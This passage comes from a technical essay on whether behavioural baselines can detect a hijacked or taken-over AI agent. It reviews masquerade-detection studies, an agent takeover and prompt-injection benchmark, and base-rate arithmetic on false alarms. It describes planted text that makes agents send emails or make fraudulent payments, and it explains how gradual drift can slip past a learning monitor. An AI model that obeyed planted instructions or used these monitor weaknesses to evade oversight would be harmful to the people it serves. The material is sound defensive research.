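| Compression | New data that compresses poorly alongside the old | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual steps from one command to the next | 69.3% | 6.7% |

The team aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% with four of the methods, but none achieved it. They adjusted the thresholds afterwards to compare the methods at equal false-positive rates. The best methods caught about 30% of the impostors' blocks at a rate of 1%, and about 70% at 5%. Detection was also slow. At the 1% setting, most methods had caught 40–50% of the intrusions after about ten blocks, or a thousand commands.

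In one intrusion, an impostor in User 9's account kept repeating the commands *sed*, *ln* and *sh*. User 9 had used all three before, but had never gone from *sed* to *ln* or from *ln* to *sh*. Scores from methods that track transitions between commands rose sharply, while the other methods' scores fell because the commands were familiar and repetitive. Measuring only the share of an agent's calls that go to each tool would likewise miss familiar tools used in an unfamiliar order.

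The impostors in this experiment were other people doing their ordinary work. Schonlau and colleagues considered this a worst case, since a real intruder would probably do something stranger. The experiment therefore tested whether software can tell two people apart, not whether it can recognise harmful behaviour. The team concluded that none of the methods could sensibly serve as the only defence against intruders.

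### Why some people were easy to imitate

A year later, Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, got better results from the same data with a simpler method called naive Bayes. It ignores the order of the commands and gives each command *c* a fixed probability for each user *u*:

*P*(*c* | *u*) = (*N*(*c*, *u*) + 0.01) / (*N*(*u*) + 0.01 *A*)

Here *N*(*c*, *u*) is how often the user ran the command in training, *N*(*u*) is the total number of training commands, and *A* is the number of different commands in the data. Without the 0.01, a command the user has never run would get a probability of zero. The software makes a second profile from the other 49 users and checks which profile makes a block more probable.

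User 47 ran *cat*, which displays a file, 2,565 times in 5,000 training commands, while the average for all users was 223. Each *cat* in a new block is therefore more than ten times as probable under User 47's profile as under the profile of everyone else. The software multiplies these ratios for all 100 commands in the block and raises an alarm if the result is too low, so many slightly unusual commands can trigger an alarm together even if none looks suspicious alone.

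With profiles that the software updated over time, the method caught 61.5% of the impostors' blocks (about 142 of 231) and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the genuine ones (about 62 of 4,769). Without updating, it wrongly flagged 4.6% of the genuine blocks.

The original experiment had given each victim different impostors, so nobody could tell whether a missed intrusion was due to the victim, the impostor or the method. Maxion and Townsend therefore ran a second test in which each of the 50 users played the impostor against all the others. Detection rates varied enormously from person to person:

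- The detector caught every impostor in User 30's account. Three commands made up 99.6% of this user's training data, and nobody else used one of them.
- It missed 60% of the impostors' blocks in User 12's account. User 12's habits were close to the average for the whole group.
- It missed 67% of the blocks in which User 38 was the impostor. About 70% of User 38's training data consisted of command sequences that at least ten users had in common.

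Many of the shared sequences probably came from built-in system scripts, which run a series of commands automatically. Across all users, the amount of shared material explained about half the variation in how well each could pass as someone else.

This is a bad sign for checks on agents. If forty buyers use the same language model with the same standing instructions, their agents will probably make much the same sequence of calls to pay an invoice, whoever asked for it. That sequence would hide an impostor, as the shared scripts did. A check could then distinguish the buyers only by what they ask for and how often.

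Maxion and Townsend also tried blocks of ten commands, because a sensible intruder would finish in far fewer than 100. The method caught 50.4% of these shorter blocks at a false-positive rate of 2.1%. They judged their results unsuitable for real use because there were too few detections and too many false alarms.

### What later work made of the problem

Researchers repeatedly used the Schonlau data. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of insider threats, lists attempts to align command sequences in pairs, compress them, and derive a grammar from each user's commands. Salsbury's master's thesis, *Masquerade detection using fortified naive Bayes* (2010), still named low detection rates and high false-positive rates as significant problems. *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT* (2023) reports that deep learning later improved accuracy. It also notes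 that finding an imitator is a different task from finding suspicious commands, and that methods for the first are poorly suited to the second.

An experiment with a year of Windows audit data suggests that a person's own history may not be enough to tell them from an impostor. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) reports that a detector trained only on the user's own sessions caught 66.7% of impostors, with a false-alarm rate of 22%. When the training also included other people's sessions, it caught 63%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. A model of one person shows what is typical of them, but not which of their habits distinguish them from other people. A delegation baseline built only from the purchasing manager's traces would have the same weakness, so her company could try adding its other buyers' traces.

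The most impressive result comes from *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach*, which criticises much of the earlier work for studying author identification instead of attacks. The study collected new data from normal users and impostors on Windows computers, and modelled how people search for information. It reports detecting all the impostors with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. This makes sense, because someone in an unfamiliar account often has to look around before he can take anything. An intruder using the manager's agent might also tell it to search for valuable files, but if he already knows what he wants, he can tell it to pay an invoice without searching first.

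All of these experiments concern someone who uses another person's account. In *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo distinguish such masqueraders from traitors, who misuse their own legitimate access. A hijacked agent is more like a traitor, because it is the right agent with the right permissions and most of its work is genuine. Researchers assessing a baseline for agents have to test it against both kinds of attack.

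### A benchmark with twelve invented principals

Shavit's Silverfort preprint of November 2026 used logged runs from AgentDojo, in which the May 2024 version of GPT-4o carried out simulated office tasks. Each run has only a handful of tool calls, too few to show a person's habits, so Shavit joined many runs into longer sessions and assigned each session to an imaginary person.

All the runs came from AgentDojo's workspace suite, which has 40 tasks. Shavit sorted these into four families: email, calendar, file storage and everything else. He created twelve principals and gave each a random mix of the four families. He drew each mix from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates shares that add up to 1, and chose a setting that tends to make them uneven. For example, one principal might have 60% email tasks and few calendar tasks, while another had mostly file tasks. He also gave each principal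 its own timing scale for the gaps between calls.

A session consisted of 20 to 30 tasks and about 51 calls. For each principal, Shavit assembled 24 normal sessions for training, 8 for validation and 20 for testing, plus 20 sessions for each of three attacks:

- In a **takeover**, another principal's tasks replace the original ones from a point between 30% and 70% of the way through the session. The intruder is always the principal whose mix of tasks differs most from the victim's.
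- In **gradual drift**, the intruder's tasks begin to appear 40% of the way through and become more and more frequent.
- In a **hijack**, one or two tasks come from runs in which planted text attacked the agent. Only the malicious calls count as attacks, and there are about two per session.

Shavit ran the cross-session and within-session baselines on windows of 20 calls. He compared both with a separate check of whether each call fits the user's current request.

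The table gives the share of attack calls that each detector flagged when it also flagged 5% of normal calls. Flagging calls at random would give 0.05.

| Detector | Takeover | Gradual drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-session baseline | 0.242 | 0.128 | 0.072 |
| Within-session baseline | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.114 |
| Check against the current request | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.762 |

The baselines carried some information about who was giving the instructions. The cross-session version flagged almost five times as many takeover calls as random flagging would, but it missed three out of four. Its result for hijacks could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval (0.037 to 0.112) includes 0.05, the rate for random flagging. The request check caught most hijacked calls but was no better than guessing against takeovers and drift.

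The baselines look better when measured by AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5. For takeovers, the cross-session baseline reached 0.771 and the within-session baseline 0.733. For drift, they reached 0.697 and 0.765, respectively. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of the manager's ordinary work. At the stricter threshold in the table, the cross-session baseline caught only 24% of takeover calls.

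### Why takeovers were hard to catch

Part of the problem is delay. If an intruder takes over halfway through a 51-call session, his first call is the 26th. The 20-call window then still contains 19 of the principal's calls, and it contains only the intruder's calls from the 45th onward. The detector therefore judges 19 of his 26 calls partly on the principal's behaviour. A shorter window would react faster, but its statistics would vary more by chance.

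Intruders are also hard to detect because they often do the same things as the victim. The principals differ in how much email, calendar and file work they do, but all of them do some of each. When an intruder asks the agent to summarise an email, the calls are the same as when the victim asks. Only the proportions of each kind of work over many tasks can distinguish the two, and a window of 20 calls covers only about ten tasks.

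Gradual drift makes the proportions even less clear, because the two people's tasks alternate. Surprisingly, the within-session baseline performed at least as well under drift as the cross-session one. This may be because it compares the agent with earlier work from the same day, which removes the normal differences between sessions.

The timing of the attacks could also have raised the within-session baseline's AUROC on drift. This baseline gives no score before the twentieth call, and drift begins at about that point in an average session. If the analysis counted the unscored early calls as normal, the 39% of normal calls without a score would automatically rank below the attacks, and even a detector with random scores could reach an AUROC of about 0.70. The measured 0.765 is 0.265 above 0.5 but only about 0.065 above that level.

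Session length mattered. In an earlier run with sessions of about 20 calls, the within-session baseline had barely started scoring when a session ended, and its AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57. A manager who gives her agent a few short jobs a day would be closer to this case than to the main experiment.

The published rates are for individual calls, so they do not show how many of the 240 takeover sessions would have set off at least one alarm, or what the intruder would have done by then. A detector that flags a quarter of an intruder's calls might eventually catch most long intrusions, but that would not help if the first call requested a payment.

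### One bad call among twenty

The baselines miss hijacks for a simpler reason, which is that an agent's normal behaviour varies by chance over short windows. If a principal's agent normally makes 20% of its calls to the mail server, that share will vary across windows of 20 calls with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The table compares two attacks.

| Event | Change in the mail server's share | Size in standard deviations |
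|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the agent send one email in place of another call | 5 points | 0.6 |
| An intruder whose work is 60% email fills the window | 40 points | 4.5 |

The first change is well within normal variation. Two malicious emails would produce a 10-point change, about 1.1 standard deviations, which is also common in ordinary sessions. A malicious email may contain the company's whole contact list, but it adds the same amount to the tool frequency as a thank-you note.

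If the malicious call does raise the score, it stays in the window for the next 19 calls, so the alarm may continue long after the damage. The alarm would not identify which call was responsible, and a reviewer would have to look through all twenty.

The request check evaluates each call separately, so nineteen normal calls don't affect its result for a bad one. It fails against takeovers because the intruder makes the requests himself. If he asks the agent to send him a file, the call that sends it matches the current request.

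### Combining the two checks

The baselines were better at detecting takeovers and the request check was better at detecting hijacks, so Shavit tried combining them. The request check gives each call an alignment score, from 0 for a call it blocks to 1 for a call that fits the request. He added the mean, trend and variance of the latest 50 scores to the baseline's measurements.

This made the cross-session baseline worse at detecting takeovers and drift, its main purpose. Its true-positive rate fell from 0.242 to 0.195 for takeovers and from 0.128 to 0.091 for drift. The rate rose from 0.072 to 0.121 for hijacks, but the request check alone had already caught 76.2% of them. The within-session baseline's results hardly changed.

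Shavit explains that an intruder's calls fit the intruder's own requests, so the alignment score doesn't indicate whether the person has changed. Including the score makes detection worse, probably because the Mahalanobis distance includes every measurement. The request check sometimes flags legitimate calls, which increases the distance of normal sessions. The detector then needs a higher threshold to keep false positives at 5%, so it misses more real takeovers.

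A cruder combination, which recorded only whether the request check had flagged any of the last ten calls, did slightly better. With it, the cross-session baseline gained 2.6 percentage points on takeovers and 2.0 on drift. Because these gains are small, a company would probably do better to run the two checks side by side and act on an alarm from either, although it would then have to deal with the false alarms from both.

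### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The experiment used only one suite of tasks. Its normal sessions all drew on the same 40 tasks, with one attack-free recording of each. A principal's 24 training sessions contained about 600 tasks, so each recording appeared about fifteen times on average. A real agent would rarely repeat a job so exactly, so often. The benchmark therefore probably understates how much normal behaviour varies, which would make attacks look easier to detect than they are.

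The imaginary principals could bias the results in either direction. Shavit always chose the intruder whose mix of tasks differed most from the principal's, but a real intruder could be a colleague with the same job. The baselines could also do worse without the invented timing scales, and the published results do not show how much of the detection depended on them. On the other hand, real people have their own contacts, suppliers and folders. The baselines could not use these differences because the imaginary principals share the same 40 tasks, with the same names and files. Shavit acknowledges that richer data might give better results.

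The model's age mainly affects the hijack results. In Shavit's live trial, the planted text reached a GPT-5.2 agent in all 20 runs, and the agent never obeyed it. The 0.762 figure therefore describes attacks on an older model that was easier to hijack, and a successful attack on a current agent might involve different calls. Silverfort's own production logs could not fill this gap. They covered a single endpoint and did not distinguish users by network address, so they varied too little to test identity.

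These results are hard to compare with those for human typists. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best methods of 2001 caught about 70% of the impostors' blocks, whereas the cross-session baseline caught 24% of takeover calls. But the older methods judged 100 commands at once and had 5,000 from each victim to learn from. Their data also came from real people, who can differ in far more ways than Shavit's twelve invented principals. The gap might mean that a principal's habits are harder to detect through an agent, or only that the invented principals had few habits to detect. To find out, someone would have to record real people using agents.

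### Detectors that learn an agent's workflow

Other researchers report much higher scores for detectors that learn from agents' traces. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested one such detector on two agents, one that recommends hospital departments to patients and one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer.

The purchasing agent follows a fixed procedure. It reads a request with the item, budget and purchasing method, finds the right category, determines the budget level and sourcing route, and calls the matching submission tool. TraceAegis learns this procedure from normal traces in three steps:

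1. It sorts the tools into levels according to which ones must come before others. Tools on the same level can appear in either order.
2. It uses the levels to split each trace into short units that make sense by themselves. If the hospital agent sends a patient to two departments, for example, each referral becomes its own unit.
3. A language model compares similar units and writes a rule for them. If patients with knee pain and patients with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule allows either symptom to lead there.

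For each new trace, the software first checks whether each unit's sequence of tools has appeared before. If so, it checks whether the details satisfy the rule. If the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the trace would fail the second check, even though the sequence of calls is familiar.

For each agent, Liu and colleagues created 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained new, malicious sequences, and the other half contained familiar sequences with details that didn't fit. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal hospital traces and 93.3% of the abnormal purchasing traces. The published precision and accuracy figures fit a test with 300 normal traces per agent, in which TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 hospital traces (roughly 3%) and 21 purchasing traces (roughly 7%).

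These numbers depend on the language model. With the smaller Gemma 3, the system caught 71.3% of the abnormal purchasing traces and, by the same arithmetic, wrongly flagged about 22% of the normal ones. The results also depend on the levels. When the hospital test was run without them, the rules mixed up several departments. The DeepSeek version still caught 90.3% of the abnormal traces, but it would have flagged almost half of the normal ones.

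The researchers also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to look for software vulnerabilities. The company's security testers hid instructions in a configuration file, which caused the agent to write its report before verifying its findings, or to run a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such changes to the workflow. The researchers do not report how many normal runs it flagged in this test, so its false alarm rate there is unknown.

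TraceAegis does well partly because its task is easier. Its agents follow set procedures, and the abnormal traces break either the procedure or the link between the input and the action. A general office assistant that books trips and edits contracts has no set procedure from which to build a baseline. TraceAegis's second check also compares the agent's actions with the details of the current case, so it partly resembles Shavit's request check and does not depend on past behaviour alone.

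The profile describes how the purchasing agent handles a request, whoever submits it, so the high scores don't measure whether TraceAegis can recognise a principal. If a colleague sat down at the manager's laptop and submitted a valid request, the agent would follow the usual steps and TraceAegis should accept the trace. Relabelling all the manager's traces as the colleague's would leave every score unchanged. Of the three baselines, this is the agent baseline, which could help detect a hijack or a faulty software update but not a takeover.

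The same applies to most of the newer detectors. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) review 90 studies published up to August 2026. Nine of these deal mainly with detecting abnormal execution. They classify two of the nine as targeting execution failures, five as targeting safety risks and two as targeting both. None of the nine targets the identity of the person giving the instructions.

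Some of the nine learn what is normal from earlier runs. According to the survey, Pathak and colleagues use features of past traces to find runs that failed without an error message, and Sanna uses them to find hidden malicious behaviour built into an agent. George and colleagues need no history, because they look for repeated calls and content, which suggest that an agent is stuck in a loop. A high score on any of these tasks shows that traces contain evidence of faults or attacks, but not that they contain evidence of whose requests the agent was carrying out.

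According to the survey, four of the nine methods can work while the agent is still running. The other five need the completed trace, by which time the agent would already have made Thursday's payment.

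## Why false alarms are frequent and how they might be reduced

In Shavit's tests, the cross-session baseline flagged 24.2% of an intruder's calls and 5% of normal ones. A company using the baseline would also need to know how rare an intruder's calls are to work out what share of its flags were right.

### When bad calls are rare

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to explain the problem. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Out of a million people, 99 of the 100 who are sick test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

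The same calculation, Bayes' theorem, works for a detector:

*P*(bad | flag) = *P*(bad) × TPR / [*P*(bad) × TPR + *P*(good) × FPR]

Suppose one agent call in 1,000 is bad (an assumed rate, not a measured one). Out of a million calls, the cross-session baseline would flag 242 of the 1,000 bad ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 good ones. About 0.5% of its flags, or one in 207, would be correct. The table shows how that share would change under different conditions. TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates.

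| Condition | True flags per million calls | False flags per million calls | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from the benchmark | 242 | 49,950 | 0.5% |
| Detector catches every bad call | 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.5% | 242 | 4,995 | 4.6% |
| Bad calls are ten times as common | 2,420 | 49,500 | 4.7% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would help more than catching every bad call. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one good call in 4,100 while still catching 24.2% of the bad ones. The company can't reach that rate just by raising the threshold, because the detector would then miss more bad calls.

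Axelsson considered a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, assuming a million audit records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught both intrusions, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, it would give 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. The one study of anomaly detection that he found suitable for comparison reported false-positive rates at least ten times too high. He added that nobody had proved the standard impossible to meet.

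The purchasing manager's company would get fewer flags, but the ratio of false flags to correct ones would be just as bad. If forty buyers each make five requests a day, and a request takes about two calls as in Shavit's sessions, their agents make about 400 calls a day. The detector would wrongly flag about 20 of those calls each day. It would correctly flag a bad call about once every ten days, and the security team would look at about 200 false flags in that time.

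People stop paying attention to alarms like that. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He mentions old advice for burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. An intruder who used the manager's agent during the month-end rush might benefit in the same way.

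The absence of a flag is not very informative either, because it would lower the chance that a call is bad only from 0.1% to 0.08%. Overall accuracy is misleading here because the detector would classify 94.9% of calls correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

### Why flags come in clusters

An intruder usually makes more than one call, so it also makes sense to judge whole sessions. Axelsson acknowledged that an impostor might affect many more records than his calculation assumed. But false flags also accumulate over a long honest session. With a false-positive rate of 5%, an honest session with 51 scored calls has an average of 2.55 false flags. If the flags were independent, 93% of honest sessions of that length would contain at least one.

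The flags are not independent, because consecutive windows in Shavit's detector share 19 of their 20 calls and usually have similar scores. One unusual burst of calendar requests could cause 20 flags in a row. If every run of false flags were that long, only about 13% of honest sessions would have one, since the average is still 2.55 flags per session. Shavit does not report the actual share.

Treating a run of flags as one alarm saves reviewers work, but most alarms would still be false. Suppose one session in 1,000 is a takeover, and the detector flags every takeover and 13% of honest sessions. Fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions would then be takeovers. Waiting for three flags in a row would not help much either, because the second and third flags come from nearly the same calls as the first.

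### Harmless reasons for unusual behaviour

Shavit measured the 5% false alarm rate on honest sessions in which each simulated person kept the same mix of work and the same model handled every task. The rate would probably be higher in real use, because people's work and software change.

A new project can cause a false alarm. If the manager starts planning a warehouse move, her agent may spend the week on calendars and contracts instead of invoices. Shavit simulated a takeover by switching to another person's mix of tasks, so a new project can leave much the same record as an intruder. A new role has a similar but lasting effect. If she covers for a colleague on leave, her agent's behaviour will start to resemble that of the colleague's agent, as it would if the colleague had taken over her session.

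Some requests are unusual because the manager rarely needs them, like the deposit for a new supplier. More data about her routine would not make that payment look ordinary. A new tool causes the same problem for everyone at once. When the company connects its agents to a travel-booking service, every buyer's first booking departs from the baseline.

Changing the language model can affect almost every measurement. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, used four models to run agents on 50 software-repair tasks. The average number of steps differed about eightfold between the models. If a company switched from one of these models to another, nearly every trace could suddenly become much longer or shorter, even though its staff were asking for the same things.

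Finally, the system may not have enough history. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends collecting data for two to four weeks before relying on a baseline. In four weeks, an agent that pays invoices once a week makes only four payment runs. Even if nothing about the work has changed, the fifth run has a 40% chance of being the largest or smallest so far, because each of the five runs has a one-in-five chance of being the largest and the same chance of being the smallest. Four weeks of data will also usually miss the end of a quarter, so the first busy quarter-end could look like an attack.

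### The same request can produce different calls

An agent's calls vary even when the person, the request and the software stay the same, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random. A different choice early in a task can lead the agent to use different tools later.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents' behaviour varies when they repeat a task, using 19 office-type tasks such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Six models attempted each task ten times, which gave 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so any variation came from the models.

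Yagubyan scored the similarity of tool order as 1 minus the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer sequence, so identical sequences score 1. The average was 0.87. For the arguments, he used the Jaccard index of the names and values at each step, which averaged only 0.69. Ten attempts at a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences, depending on the model.

Vague requests increased the variation. On tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the arguments had a similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.72 on more specific tasks. "Pay whatever is due this week" is also rather vague, since the agent has to decide where to look and what counts as due.

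This variation could easily hide a bad call. If the manager's usual payment run has 13 calls and a planted email leads the agent to add one fraudulent payment call, the sequence similarity is 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93. That run is closer to the usual one than two legitimate attempts at the same task typically were to each other in Yagubyan's experiment. The comparison is rough, because his tasks usually took only a few calls, and a single difference lowers the score of a short sequence more.

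The arguments varied mostly in harmless ways, such as the wording of a search, and how consistent they were had no significant relationship with whether the agent completed the task correctly. A baseline should still check arguments, because some should never change between attempts, such as the account number for the same invoice. A detector that treats all arguments alike will raise false alarms about search phrases, and may become so tolerant of variation that it also accepts a wrong account number.

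About 60% of the differences between attempts began in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests comparing just those steps with a reference trace. This would take little computation and would help find inconsistent runs, but it would be a poor way to find hijacks. The purchasing agent starts by searching the inbox and opening an invoice, and it can't obey a planted instruction until it has read it, so the hijack would appear only in later steps.

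Mehta found similar variation in a larger experiment with 200 questions that required the agent to combine information from several documents. Each of four models answered every question ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs.

| Model | Average number of different action sequences in ten runs | Average spread in the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 36.0% |
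| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 64.9% |

The spread is the difference between the longest and shortest runs, divided by the longest. An office agent with 28 tools has many more ways to vary than these agents, which could only search, retrieve a document or give an answer.

Better models may reduce the problem, but perhaps not quickly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. They measured consistency partly by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between repeated runs and the Levenshtein distance between the runs' sequences, which other designs use to compare new activity with a baseline. However, their overall score also covers robustness and predictability, so it does not show how much the consistency of the calls has changed.

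### Comparing like with like

One way to reduce false alarms is to use a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals, which *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes as part of a larger system for controlling agents. The manager's agent pays invoices and books trips, and a single baseline has to cover both. With separate baselines, a week of travel bookings would look normal if the agent was working on travel.

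MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare events and tools with the baseline for the current goal. For measurements such as response time, it uses the Mann–Whitney *U* test, which pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent one is larger. If nothing has changed, the recent value should be larger in about half the pairs.

Suppose the baseline response times are 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, and the recent ones are 6, 7, 8 and 60. In all 16 pairings of a recent time with a baseline time, the recent one is longer. There are 70 ways to divide eight ranked values into two groups of four, and only two of them separate the groups completely, so complete separation in either direction would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The result would be the same if the longest response took 9 seconds instead of 60, so one long pause can't dominate the score. But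 the 3% figure is correct only if the response times are independent. When a server is busy, several responses in a row are slow, so false alarms would be more common than 3%.

An agent could declare a convenient goal to make a bad action look normal. MI9 therefore adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside evidence support the change of goal. If a goal has little history, MI9 can borrow a baseline from similar goals. If it can't, it starts with conservative thresholds and refines them as it collects data.

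Separate baselines leave less data for each goal. They also do little to stop an intruder who asks for an ordinary payment, since the system would compare it with the manager's other payments.

Wang and colleagues report results only for MI9 as a whole, so it is unclear how well the goal-specific baselines work on their own. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in a test with 1,033 scenarios, but language models wrote the scenarios and logs and also scored the results. The published false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by detections, not by harmless events, so it can't be used in the base-rate calculation above.

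The mix of scenarios also makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in an office. About 65% of the scenarios contained an attack, and the other 362 were benign. If a detector flagged 24.2% of those attacks and 5% of the benign scenarios, 90% of its flags would be right. If one call in 1,000 were bad, the same detection rates would make only 0.5% of its flags right.

Comparing an agent with its peer group can remove changes that affect everyone. Suppose the manager's agent makes 60% more payments than usual in the last week of March, while the other buyers' agents make 50% more. Relative to the group, her increase is only about 7%. The comparison wouldn't help if her own supplier went bankrupt, because the other buyers would have no reason to change. It could also hide a fraud that reached all forty buyers at once, such as a fake invoice sent to the whole department.

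AWS recommends checking whether anomalies coincide with configuration or model updates. If every agent started making shorter runs an hour after an update, the update is the likely cause. But the company shouldn't ignore all alarms after an update, because an intruder could wait for one, and the update itself may have made the agent worse. It would be safer to run a set of standard jobs several times on both the old and new versions before the change. The company would then know roughly how much change to expect, but it would have to pay for the test runs and keep the jobs up to date. This also works only if the provider announces its changes in advance.

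### Requiring a second signal

Another option is to raise an alarm only when two signals agree. If two independent signals each caught 24.2% of bad calls and flagged 5% of good ones, together they would raise an alarm on 5.9% of bad calls and 0.25% of good ones. With one bad call in 1,000, about 2.3% of alarms would be correct, compared with 0.5% for one signal alone. But the system would miss 94% of the bad calls.

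The improvement would be smaller in practice because harmless changes often affect several signals at once. A new project changes which tools the agent uses, which files it opens and how long it takes, so all three signals could falsely indicate a problem.

The choice of signals to combine also matters. Shavit's cross-session baseline was better at catching takeovers, and his check against the current request was better at catching hijacks. If the two checks made their errors independently and both had to agree, the system would catch about 1.3% of takeover calls and 5.5% of hijacked ones. Requiring agreement is more useful when the signals respond to the same attack but have different harmless causes. For a takeover, these could be unfamiliar typing, which a new keyboard can also cause, and an unusual request, which a new project can also cause. An intruder who sends instructions without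 typing on the user's laptop would avoid this check.

Shavit tested using a reasoning model to review calls that the request check had flagged. The model used the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls to decide whether each flagged call was necessary. It cleared 23 of 73 harmless calls and only 1 of 238 malicious ones, taking a median of 3.6 seconds per decision. That delay would be worthwhile before a payment. However, like the request check, the model would probably clear an intruder's calls, so it is not a good way to review alarms about who is giving the instructions.

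A simpler measure in the same tests exempted calls that only read the user's own data, such as calendar look-ups. This cut the share of harmless calls flagged by the request check from 25.0% to 13.9%. It did not let through any more attacks at the first harmful step, because an attacker normally needs the agent to send or change something. The exemption did not cover opening web pages, since an agent can leak data through the address it requests. A baseline could likewise learn from every call but interrupt the agent only before calls with outside effects. It would still need to detect an intruder who only reads confidential files on the manager's screen.

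### Asking instead of blocking

A flag that is right 0.5% of the time is too weak to justify blocking the manager's payments, but it may justify asking her a question. If a fraudulent payment would cost the company $20,000, the expected loss from ignoring such a flag is about $100, which is worth a minute of her time to avoid. The same flag on a calendar look-up is not worth a minute, so the company should ask only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

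The calculation assumes she will read the question and answer it correctly. If her agent makes ten calls a day and the system asks her about every flagged call, she will get a question every other day on average. Only one question in 207 would concern a bad call, so she could click "yes" for more than a year before one came up, and by then she might have stopped reading the questions.

The system also has to ask the right person. An intruder may be at the user's laptop, so the question should go to her phone or require a fresh login. If a planted email has hijacked the agent, the user is the right person to ask, but she needs to see the payee, the account number and where the agent found that number, not just "Do you want to continue?"

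AWS suggests sending each type of anomaly to a different place. Slow responses would trigger an automatic investigation, unusual behaviour would go to a human reviewer, and security problems would go straight to the people who handle emergencies. This keeps alerts about slow servers out of the security team's queue. But someone has to write rules that sort anomalies before their causes are known, and Thursday's payment could be either a change of supplier or a theft.

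### A baseline that keeps learning

Many harmless changes would stop causing alarms if the system learned from them. AWS warns that a system whose baseline is fixed at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. It recommends updating the baseline weekly for agents that are still changing often, and monthly or less often for stable ones. But the system could also learn from bad behaviour. Axelsson noted that an attacker could gradually teach a self-learning detector to accept the attack as normal.

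In a simple model, no learning speed solves both problems. Suppose the baseline is a moving average that gives each new day a weight of *α*, and the system raises an alarm when a day is more than two standard deviations from it. If behaviour shifts in one direction by *d* each day, its distance from the baseline settles at *d*/*α*. An intruder can therefore avoid an alarm by keeping *d* below 2*α* standard deviations. The table compares this gradual shift with an honest change of five standard deviations, such as a new role, and ignores ordinary daily variation.

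| Weight of each new day | False alarms after the honest change | Shift an intruder could hide in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 days | 20 standard deviations |
| 1% | 92 days | 2 standard deviations |
| 0% (fixed baseline) | Every day from then on | No continuing shift beyond 2 standard deviations |

A baseline that learns quickly soon adapts to the manager's new role, but it also lets a patient intruder change almost anything. Slower learning limits what the intruder can change, but the manager's new role then triggers false alarms for three months.

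Leaving flagged sessions out of the training data can make false alarms more frequent. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve and the system flags the most extreme 5% of normal sessions. Without those sessions, the standard deviation in the training data falls by about 13%. If the company sets the new limits in the same way, the system will flag almost 9% of normal sessions next time, even though behaviour has not changed. Each further round of training would narrow the baseline again and increase false alarms.

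A better rule is to learn from a flagged session once somebody has confirmed that it was legitimate. Daon's approved retraining does roughly this for the person's own behaviour, and MI9's check on goal changes plays a similar role for the agent. When the manager takes on a new role, for example, her employer could confirm the change, and the system could start a new baseline immediately instead of raising alarms for weeks. Approval is less useful against slow manipulation, because no single day's behaviour is unusual enough to trigger a request for confirmation.

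Trusted snapshots can help with slow changes. The company could compare the current baseline with a snapshot from six months earlier and show the manager the main differences, such as eleven new suppliers and payments that go out three days sooner. Small daily steps that never caused an alarm would add up to a visible change. The manager would still have to remember which changes she had asked for, and some of the differences might come from a model update during that time. An intruder could also have been collecting payments for most of the six months before the comparison.

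## Whether similarity to past behaviour shows what the person wants

Even a detector that made no statistical errors would only measure how far an agent's work is from its past work. Security companies nevertheless present such measurements as evidence of intent. Lasso's *Introducing Intent Security* proposes "historical modeling to define normal intent, scope, and authority", and Daon says its first patent protects the bond between a person and an agent by detecting "unacceptable drift". The argument behind these claims needs three premises:

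1. A person's aims leave regular traces in what they do and ask for.
2. A faithful agent reproduces those regularities.
3. A compromised agent departs from them.

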